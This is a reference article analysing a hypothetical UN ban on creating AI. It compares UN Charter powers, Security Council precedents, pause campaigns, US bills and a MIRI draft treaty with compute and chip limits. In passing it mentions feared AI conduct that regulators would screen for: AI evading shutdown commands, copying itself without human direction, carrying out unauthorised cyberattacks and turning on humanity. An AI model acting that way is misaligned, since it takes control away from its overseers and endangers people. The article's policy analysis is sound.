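# A United Nations Ban on Creating AI: The Proposals and the Arguments For and Against

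## What a UN ban on creating AI would mean

A United Nations ban on creating artificial intelligence (AI) would make it illegal for any person, company or government to build AI, on the grounds that AI might one day destroy humanity. No such ban exists. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, keeps a running list of what UN bodies have done about AI. Its entries reach October 2026 and include resolutions, expert panels and Security Council debates, but no ban. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed narrower restrictions, which can be compared with a total ban as the extreme case.

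The case for a ban rests on the fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025), a review essay on AI and international law, describes two versions of that fear. Machines whose goals differ from people's may turn on humanity, or a superintelligence may come to regard its creators as people regard dogs or ants. Some people who give this warning build AI systems themselves. The main objection is that a ban would hold back human development, meaning growth in people's health, education, income and real choices. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, observes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed" uses and being left behind.

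Supporters of a ban can cite Article 1 of the United Nations Charter of 1945, which puts preventing and removing threats to peace first among the organisation's purposes, while opponents can cite Article 55, which commits it to promote higher standards of living and economic and social progress.

People who want to restrain AI use several terms that differ in legal effect. A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity with no set end, though it may name conditions for lifting it. A moratorium, or pause, halts the activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Pacing slows the activity without halting it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier". *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains this as slowing development until safety work and independent oversight can catch up. The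 imagined ruling is a ban as defined here.

### Which AI the ban would cover

Almost all present-day AI is made with machine learning. Engineers start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, give it examples, measure how far its answers are from the right ones, and change the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They then repeat the process, using trillions of words of text for the largest models. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word of a passage, and is then trained further to follow instructions. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they discover many of them only by testing the finished model.

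Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ of them a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip more than three hundred years, or ten thousand chips about twelve days. Runs of that size need large buildings full of expensive hardware. Regulators can limit compute before a model is trained, but they can't do the same for abilities that appear only afterwards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) discusses a proposal for such a limit, in which an international organisation would oversee a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute while the benefits of safer systems remained available to all. Compute is a crude measure of ability, since a better training method can produce a more capable model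 with the same number of operations.

The word "AI" covers systems of very different power. Ordinary AI does a narrow job, such as sorting mail. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as the technology advances. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet.

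Read literally, a ban on "creating AI" would forbid anyone to make another spam filter, translation service or hospital program that marks possible tumours on a scan. Chesterman applies the term AI to systems that can perform specific tasks that humans typically do and that require cognitive functions, and UNRIC reproduces a UN description that refers to "self-learning, adaptive systems". All three programs fit both descriptions. The ban would also forbid the protein modelling for which researchers won the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. A ban on superintelligence would affect none of this work. A ban on new frontier models would allow spam filters and scan readers but stop companies from training more capable successors to today's general chatbots.

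A ban on creating AI would leave existing systems in use, so a hospital could keep running the scan-reading program it had last year. But engineers retrain programs when conditions change, such as when spammers change their wording or hospitals buy new scanners. Under a strict reading, retraining would count as creating AI, and without it existing systems would gradually become less accurate.

A ban on superintelligence alone would also have an unclear boundary, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this in Article I, which prohibits superintelligence and also, "due to the uncertainty", any activity that materially advances toward it. Such a rule would still allow AI that reads medical scans but might prohibit large general-purpose models,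 which are the subject of most of the practical debate.

### Which UN body could issue it

The UN Charter divides the powers relevant to a ban on creating AI among bodies that can do quite different things. The UN has no parliament or supreme court that could "rule" on AI.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow the Assembly to discuss almost any matter and make recommendations, including on the principles of disarmament. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the election of non-permanent members of the Security Council. A resolution that no one may create AI would be only a recommendation, even if all 193 states voted for it. It would presumably count as one on peace and security, which under Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

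The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member agrees to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. To make a ban binding, the Council would have to determine under Article 39 that the creation of AI is a threat to the peace, and then decide on measures under Article 41, which covers everything short of armed force. That takes nine votes, and any permanent member can veto the resolution by voting against it. How Article 39 applies to AI is unsettled. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, which appeared after a Council dialogue on AI in September 2026, calls the implications of AI for such findings "underdeveloped". It also judges that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a dedicated AI committee or a new agenda item,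 which would require much less agreement than a worldwide ban.

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges only the parties to a case to comply with the judgment. Under Article 96, the General Assembly or the Security Council may also request an advisory opinion on a legal question. These opinions carry authority but are not binding. In both roles the judges apply existing law, so they could hardly announce a general ban on AI that no treaty or custom contains.

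States can also make new law by treaty, often in negotiations hosted by the UN. A treaty binds only the states that join it, with one relevant exception. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment to the Charter takes effect for all members, including those that opposed it, once two-thirds of them have ratified it. Those two-thirds must include all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five could also block an amendment giving the General Assembly power to legislate on AI.

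### Two resolutions that bound every state

A state ordinarily takes on a new general duty only by agreeing to it. The Security Council made exceptions in two resolutions, passed in 2001 and 2004, which are the nearest legal model for a binding ban.

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001) seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It obliges all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of those involved and deny them safe haven. The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor how states carried out the resolution, and called on every state to report to the committee within 90 days. The vote was unanimous, according to the UN's press release, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

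The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) uses the same method against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States must not support non-state actors that seek such weapons, must pass and enforce laws that prohibit those actors from making or acquiring them, and must control related materials at home and at the border. States' first reports were due within six months.

Both resolutions rest on Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to the peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing paper for the think tank Chatham House, point out that the Council had otherwise used Chapter VII against particular situations or conduct, whereas these resolutions address a form of behaviour wherever it occurs. The international lawyer Stefan Talmon, whose definition appears in the critical article *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*,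 says international legislation is marked by "the general and abstract character of the obligations imposed". Such obligations also usually have no time limit. A ban on creating AI would clearly be legislation by this definition.

The method of Resolution 1540 could be applied to AI fairly easily. The Council would declare the creation of AI a threat to the peace, order every government to outlaw it, and appoint a committee to collect reports. The ban would reach companies through national criminal law. The substance of the resolution fits much less well, because its prohibitions concern non-state actors, which a footnote defines as those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as wide enough to include ordinary commercial enterprises that lack government authorisation. A ban on AI copied from that text would close an unlicensed laboratory,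 but would no longer apply once a government had licensed the laboratory or taken it over. The resolution's duty to control materials does cover state holdings, but it requires states only to guard them, not to give them up.

The nuclear powers gave up nothing in 2004. The Council wrote into the resolution that it would not alter rights and obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits the five permanent members to keep nuclear weapons. Norway objected that non-proliferation and disarmament belong together. The Council also stated that its measures should not hamper cooperation on nuclear, chemical and biological technology for peaceful purposes. This was a concession to concerns about development, and a literal ban on AI could not make it. A meaningful AI ban would have to bind the United States and China, which are home to the leading developers and hold vetoes on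 the Council. Neither resolution required a comparable sacrifice from a permanent member.

States also disagree about whether the Council should make laws of this kind. In the 2004 debate, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst report, India objected that the Council was assuming the power to legislate for the whole world and would then supervise its own legislation. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its representative asked. India also feared for the balance between the Council and the Assembly. The concern is justified, since 178 of the 193 UN members have no vote in the Council. Other speakers thought a negotiated treaty would be more appropriate, although they conceded that negotiation can take years. A 2017 paper from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) notes that no formal process exists for reviewing the Council's decisions, so there is no obvious remedy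 for a bad law. The ultimate checks are political, and they include states refusing to comply.

Defenders of the practice can point to Article 39 of the Charter, which refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not restrict the Council to one country or one crisis. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst accept that everyone must treat the resolutions as valid unless the Court takes up such a case and decides otherwise. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the claim that the Council has acquired a power to legislate and regards these resolutions as a misuse of its powers, but holds that they are still binding. He adds that the Council has largely refrained from adopting more of them over the past decade. By contrast, Musmeci (2023) notes that states welcomed and widely sponsored later general resolutions on foreign terrorist fighters.

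Governments will accept legislation from the Security Council when it requires them to suppress people they already want to suppress. A ban on AI would require some governments to close their own most valuable companies. The precedents are therefore stronger evidence that the Council could lawfully impose a ban than that it would.

### The day after, in a state that refuses

If a government let a large AI laboratory on its territory stay open despite a UN ban, the immediate consequences would depend on how the ban was adopted.

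If the General Assembly passed a resolution against creating AI, laboratories could continue their work, and a government that let them would break no law. That government would face criticism abroad and perhaps at home, where opponents could quote the resolution in parliament. The Assembly cannot impose sanctions itself, and Article 11 of the UN Charter requires it to refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Security Council.

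If the Council has imposed the ban and the state has no permanent seat, the refusal is a breach of the Charter. The government cannot use a conflicting trade or technology treaty as a defence, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority. It also cannot stop enforcement by calling AI a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which protects domestic jurisdiction, makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Even so, the laboratory could open. If the ban followed the pattern of the Council's 2001 and 2004 resolutions, the first visible event would be a missing report, three to six months later.

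In 2004 Pakistan worried that a Chapter VII resolution might by itself authorise coercion. Britain replied that "any enforcement action would require a new Council decision". To enforce an AI ban, the Council could make a new decision under Article 41 to interrupt trade and communications, which might include a laboratory's chip imports and data links. Article 42 would allow force if such measures proved inadequate. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call the Charter's scheme for placing national troops at the Council's disposal "a dead letter", so the Council would have to authorise willing states to act. Any of the five permanent members could veto each of these steps, so a state with an ally among them could remain in breach for years.

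If the state refusing to comply were a permanent member of the Security Council, it would have vetoed the ban in the first place. It could conceivably have voted in favour and changed its mind later, in which case the resolution would still bind it, but it could veto any attempt at enforcement. *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* describes the five permanent members as enjoying impunity in this respect, because no Chapter VII measure against one of them can pass. Given where AI developers are based, a permanent member is the most likely state to refuse. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, have their hands on "the brakes". Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told him that any UN role beyond convening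 discussions depends on persuading the American government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

A judgment of the International Court of Justice binds a state only if that state has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court's advisory opinions are not binding even on states that have. If a state had accepted jurisdiction and a neighbour won a judgment against it over an AI laboratory, perhaps under the existing duty not to harm other countries, the state would have to comply. If it did not, the neighbour could turn to the Security Council under Article 94 of the UN Charter, where the veto would again apply.

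A state that declines to join the treaty breaks no rule, but it may face consequences sooner than a state that defies the Council. Under Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties lose access to them. A laboratory in a non-party state would still be legal there, but it could not get new chips if the countries that make them had joined. The same article commits parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in outside states.

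How far those measures could go depends on the UN Charter as well as the treaty. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against any state, Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 103 ranks the Charter above every other agreement. Training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack, so on the ordinary reading the parties could refuse to sell chips to a state outside the treaty but could not lawfully bomb its data centre without Security Council authorisation.

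## Proposed bans and pauses compared, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed many bans and pauses on AI, none of which would cover all of it. The proposals differ on which work must stop, for how long, who must comply, what would allow the work to resume, and what happens to violators.

### Letters and campaigns, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including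 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute acknowledged that companies had instead put vast sums into infrastructure for larger training runs. Some commentators credit the letter with pushing governments to take up the subject. That is plausible, since Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, but the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months before the letter.

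Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, thought six months was far too short because alignment (making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) might take decades to solve. He wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of present-day AI, and others objected that the letter focused on a science-fiction future at the expense of current problems. Bill Gates declined to sign because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything.

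The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in May 2023. It took up the demand but dropped the six-month limit. Its members want a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would be allowed to train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and to release it only once it had no dangerous capabilities. Meindertsma has called for binding treaties to put this into effect.

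In September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced a different approach, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The signatories left the choice to governments but gave examples: designing biological weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating people, and AI systems that copy themselves without human direction. They also wanted strong enforcement and an independent body to run it. The UN information centre's list of AI measures, which runs to October 2026, includes no such agreement.

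A month later the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported lifting it and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern machine learning. Other signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the British businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

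### Bills and essays, 2025 and 2026

Legislators then began to draft rules with legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two American senators introduced in September 2025, is close to ordinary regulation. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would require developers to put advanced AI systems through a federal testing programme before deployment, and would fine anyone who did not comply at least a million dollars a day. The tests would include deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

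In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own.

Sanders went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The same month,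 Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It is a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without the government's support. Canadian lawmakers have also campaigned for limits.

Outside parliaments, some writers in 2026 have called for stopping AI development and others for slowing it. In June, an essay in the online magazine *Persuasion* urged a global moratorium. In July, AI company employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

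The table compares the main texts. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two rows because its ban and its pause work differently.

| Text | What must stop | For how long | Who must obey | What ends the halt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories, voluntarily | The end of the period, with safety rules ready | None, unless governments step in |
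| PauseAI, from May 2023 | Training the most powerful general AI | No date | Developers in all countries, through treaties | A guarantee of safety | An international agency |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments would choose | No end | States that agree, and people under their laws | Nothing | An independent body |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Deploying untested advanced AI | Until the developer complies | Developers operating in the United States | Taking part in federal testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
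| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Until Congress acts | Companies in the United States | An AI safety law | Federal law and chip export controls |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Nothing; development slows | No date | AI companies, later governments | Safety work and oversight catching up | Outside evaluators inside companies |
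| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Any person or company under American law | Only another Act of Congress | Prison, dissolution of companies, forfeiture |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing other advanced AI | Until a new department is ready | The same | Federal rules and model reviews | The same |

### What would end the halt

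The proposed six-month pause would have ended whether or not anyone had made AI safer. PauseAI's supporters call their halt temporary, but it might never end if governments took the required "guarantee" of safety literally. Engineers cannot guarantee the safety even of bridges or aircraft, and nobody has a method for proving what a large language model will do in every situation.

Under the 2025 statement, lifting the prohibition depends on the judgment of scientists and the public. This condition is more realistic, but the signatories did not say who would measure the consensus or how much agreement would be enough. AI researchers disagree strongly about the risk, so a small group of dissenters could keep the prohibition in place, or a company could claim early that the condition had been met. An international ban with this condition would need to name a body to decide when it had been met.

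Sanders and Casar's pause ends when the new federal department is running and has set rules and a review process for models. A court could check these conditions, but they could be met without any progress in making AI safe. A president could end the pause quickly by approving weak rules or prolong it by issuing none. Even an administration acting in good faith would need time, since major federal rules often take more than a year to write.

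The Act's ban on superintelligence has no condition for lifting it, so the bill is stricter than the statement that Bengio and Hinton signed, which would let people build superintelligence once they knew how to do so safely. The difference is smaller in practice. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to reverse the ban, and any later Congress could do so, whether or not scientists agreed. A ban in a treaty or a Security Council resolution would be harder to undo, because other states would have a say.

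### Who must obey, and what happens to those who refuse

The 2023 letter depended on every leading laboratory agreeing to stop at the same time, and its signatories had no power over any of them. Amodei's proposal has a milder form of the same problem, because a company can accept outside evaluators without falling behind its rivals.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would carry criminal penalties. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers, and for unaffiliated individuals, who recklessly violate the law. On that account, executives and people who work alone would be more exposed to prison than ordinary engineers. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare the prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its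 authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved in a violation. It could also face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The new department could also act before any trial. Companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute the models the law covers, and approval before deploying them. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. If a company had already built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction.

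The prohibitions in Sanders and Casar's bill would apply only in the United States. For other countries, the bill would make it United States policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls. A laboratory in China would commit no offence under the bill, whereas the United Nations ruling imagined in this reference would bind it, at least on paper. But the bill would give prosecutors real power over some of the world's leading developers, and if it passed, it would probably do more to limit AI over the next few years.

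The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has since repeated the call for a pause, a regulator and a ban. But both bills are still in committee, and unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the Act, then either win Trump's signature or override his veto with two-thirds of both chambers.

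The Act has support from some of the people it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support counts against the claim that only outsiders who misunderstand the technology want a ban, but it does not show how common their view is among their colleagues.

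### Between a total ban and ordinary regulation

Every proposal in the table would still allow spam filters, translation services and scan readers, which a literal ban on creating AI would forbid. The 2023 letter explicitly states that it does not seek "a pause on AI development in general". The 2025 statement opens by acknowledging that AI tools may improve health and prosperity.

The Risk Evaluation Act is the closest to ordinary regulation, since a developer who submits to testing may go on working, much as a drug company may sell a medicine after trials. Amodei's essay is similar in that it proposes slower development but no prohibition. The red lines would forbid particular conduct but not research. Some governments already have bans of this kind. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The 2025 statement would ban a whole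 class of technology, superintelligence, which does not exist yet. How much present work it would stop depends on whether governments also banned the steps that lead there.

The 2023 letter and the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act go further, because they would stop work that companies are doing now. Of the proposals in the table, PauseAI's comes closest to the imagined ruling, since its halt would be worldwide and have no fixed length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence, which allows limits on chips as well as on training, goes further still. The data centre moratorium is harder to rank. It would not ban any model, but ordinary AI services run in the same buildings as the most advanced ones, so a long halt to construction could also affect services such as translation.

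Landes reports that the Act's pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4. The sponsors have therefore set their threshold at roughly the level of the open letter three and a half years earlier, although developers have since gone far beyond it. The European Union uses the same threshold to regulate AI development rather than pause it. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

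Because the threshold is now low for the largest companies, the American pause would also stop many of their smaller competitors. It would spare most specialised science. AlphaFold 2, the protein model behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took less than a thousandth of 10²⁵ operations to train. Users of today's chatbots would probably notice little at first. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, though it could delay their successors. The pause would therefore hold back human development mainly by blocking general-purpose models that nobody has built yet, and the size of that loss depends on how useful those models would have been.

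### Whether anyone can define superintelligence

Opponents of a superintelligence ban argue that nobody can say where very capable AI ends and superintelligence begins. The proposals' differing definitions give some support to this objection. The 2025 statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar in their summary of 3 September, which covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the wording had changed to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints.

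The choice of wording could decide whether a product on the market is legal. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that equals people at most intellectual work. If he was right, the wording the sponsors published that day would have made Astra an illegal superintelligence and required a federal agency to supervise its destruction. The 23 September wording would not ban a system merely for equalling human performance. Under the 2025 statement's wording, Astra would be covered only if it beat the best people at nearly everything.

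Better drafting would remove some of this uncertainty, but two problems would remain. First, human ability has no single scale. A program can outdo every mathematician and still fail at a task that a child finds easy, so the result depends on which tasks the examiner counts. Second, a company that tests a finished model might discover that it had broken the law only after building the forbidden system.

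Sanders and Casar partly address this difficulty with a second definition, which does not depend on comparison with people. AI also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. This describes the feared outcome, but no one could safely test for it directly. The sponsors therefore also list narrower capabilities that evaluators can look for, such as evading a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This is easier to observe than intelligence, though regulators would still have to decide how much human involvement exempts a project.

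Another solution is to set a measurable limit well below the level considered dangerous. The Future of Life Institute suggested compute as a stand-in for a model's power soon after its 2023 letter, and the Act's pause works this way. Developers know in advance whether a project exceeds the limit. But compute is a crude measure of ability, so the limit will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and it would have to fall over time as training methods improve.

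The sponsors leave the remaining judgments to the new department and a board of AI experts, who could revise the rules as the technology changed. That works well enough for licences but is harder to defend for prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. The recklessness requirement reported by Tom's Guide would help prosecutors defend the law, because it protects a developer who had no reason to expect a superintelligence. A developer whose own tests showed a system outperforming human experts in one field after another would have a much weaker defence.

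Politics has made the word "superintelligence" even less precise. Common Dreams reports that Trump told the General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. This would not by itself defeat a ban, since a law can supply its own definition. But UN negotiators would start from texts in which one government used "super intelligence" for all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

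Officials enforcing a bare ban on superintelligence might have no clear violation to act on until the dangerous system was already running. This is a strong objection to a bare ban, but a much weaker one to a ban that also sets a compute limit and lists forbidden capabilities. However, the more detailed ban would also stop some work that may be harmless, and its supporters have to justify that loss.

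## The terms of a draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed ban of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary that explains the drafting choices and cites older treaties with similar terms. Scher and his colleagues call their numerical limits guesses and expect governments to negotiate their own.

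The agreement would stop general AI from becoming more capable but would let existing systems such as ChatGPT keep running. The halt is meant to begin before anyone builds AI that can do AI research by itself, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

### Who would run it

The United States and China would found a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and the budget and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, oversee AI training and decide which research to restrict. Either founder could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

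Taiwan needs a special arrangement because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there and China claims the island. The paper suggests something similar to Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

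### Limits on training and chips

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule | Models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | AlphaFold 2 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions | GPT-4 |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | Large upgrades to today's chatbots |

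The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the threshold reported for Sanders and Casar's pause. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The draft would prevent large changes to these models but would not withdraw them, since the public has downloaded many of them and no government could collect the copies. A hospital could still retrain its scan-reading program without asking anyone, because such programs need far less than 10²² operations.

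For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to give the technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute it would use. Inspectors from the United States and China would attend, and training could not start until both countries had approved it in writing. An American company would therefore need China's written approval to train a model the size of GPT-3. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could stop it if the model showed worrying abilities.

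The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training hard to evade. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. States would have 120 days to find larger clusters and bring them into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

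The drafters chose the limit of sixteen chips partly by calculating how long a forbidden training run would take. At the reduced precision that developers often use for training, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice its rate at ordinary precision. Sixteen of them running at half capacity perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would be safer, but the drafters expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to find even under the present limit.

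The technical body would also monitor chip factories and approve every sale of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, so there are few places to watch. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Article VIII would allow research on narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. Under Article IV, the technical body could approve even training runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety testing, but either founding government could veto an exemption.

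### Why the draft restricts research as well

If a treaty limited only compute, better training methods would gradually make the limit useless. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, and the model was still near the state of the art in August 2025.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. To fit under the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴, the compute required would have to fall a hundredfold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, this takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it takes about 2.6 years. In either case, developers could train the model without breaking the training rules long before a halt of decades was over.

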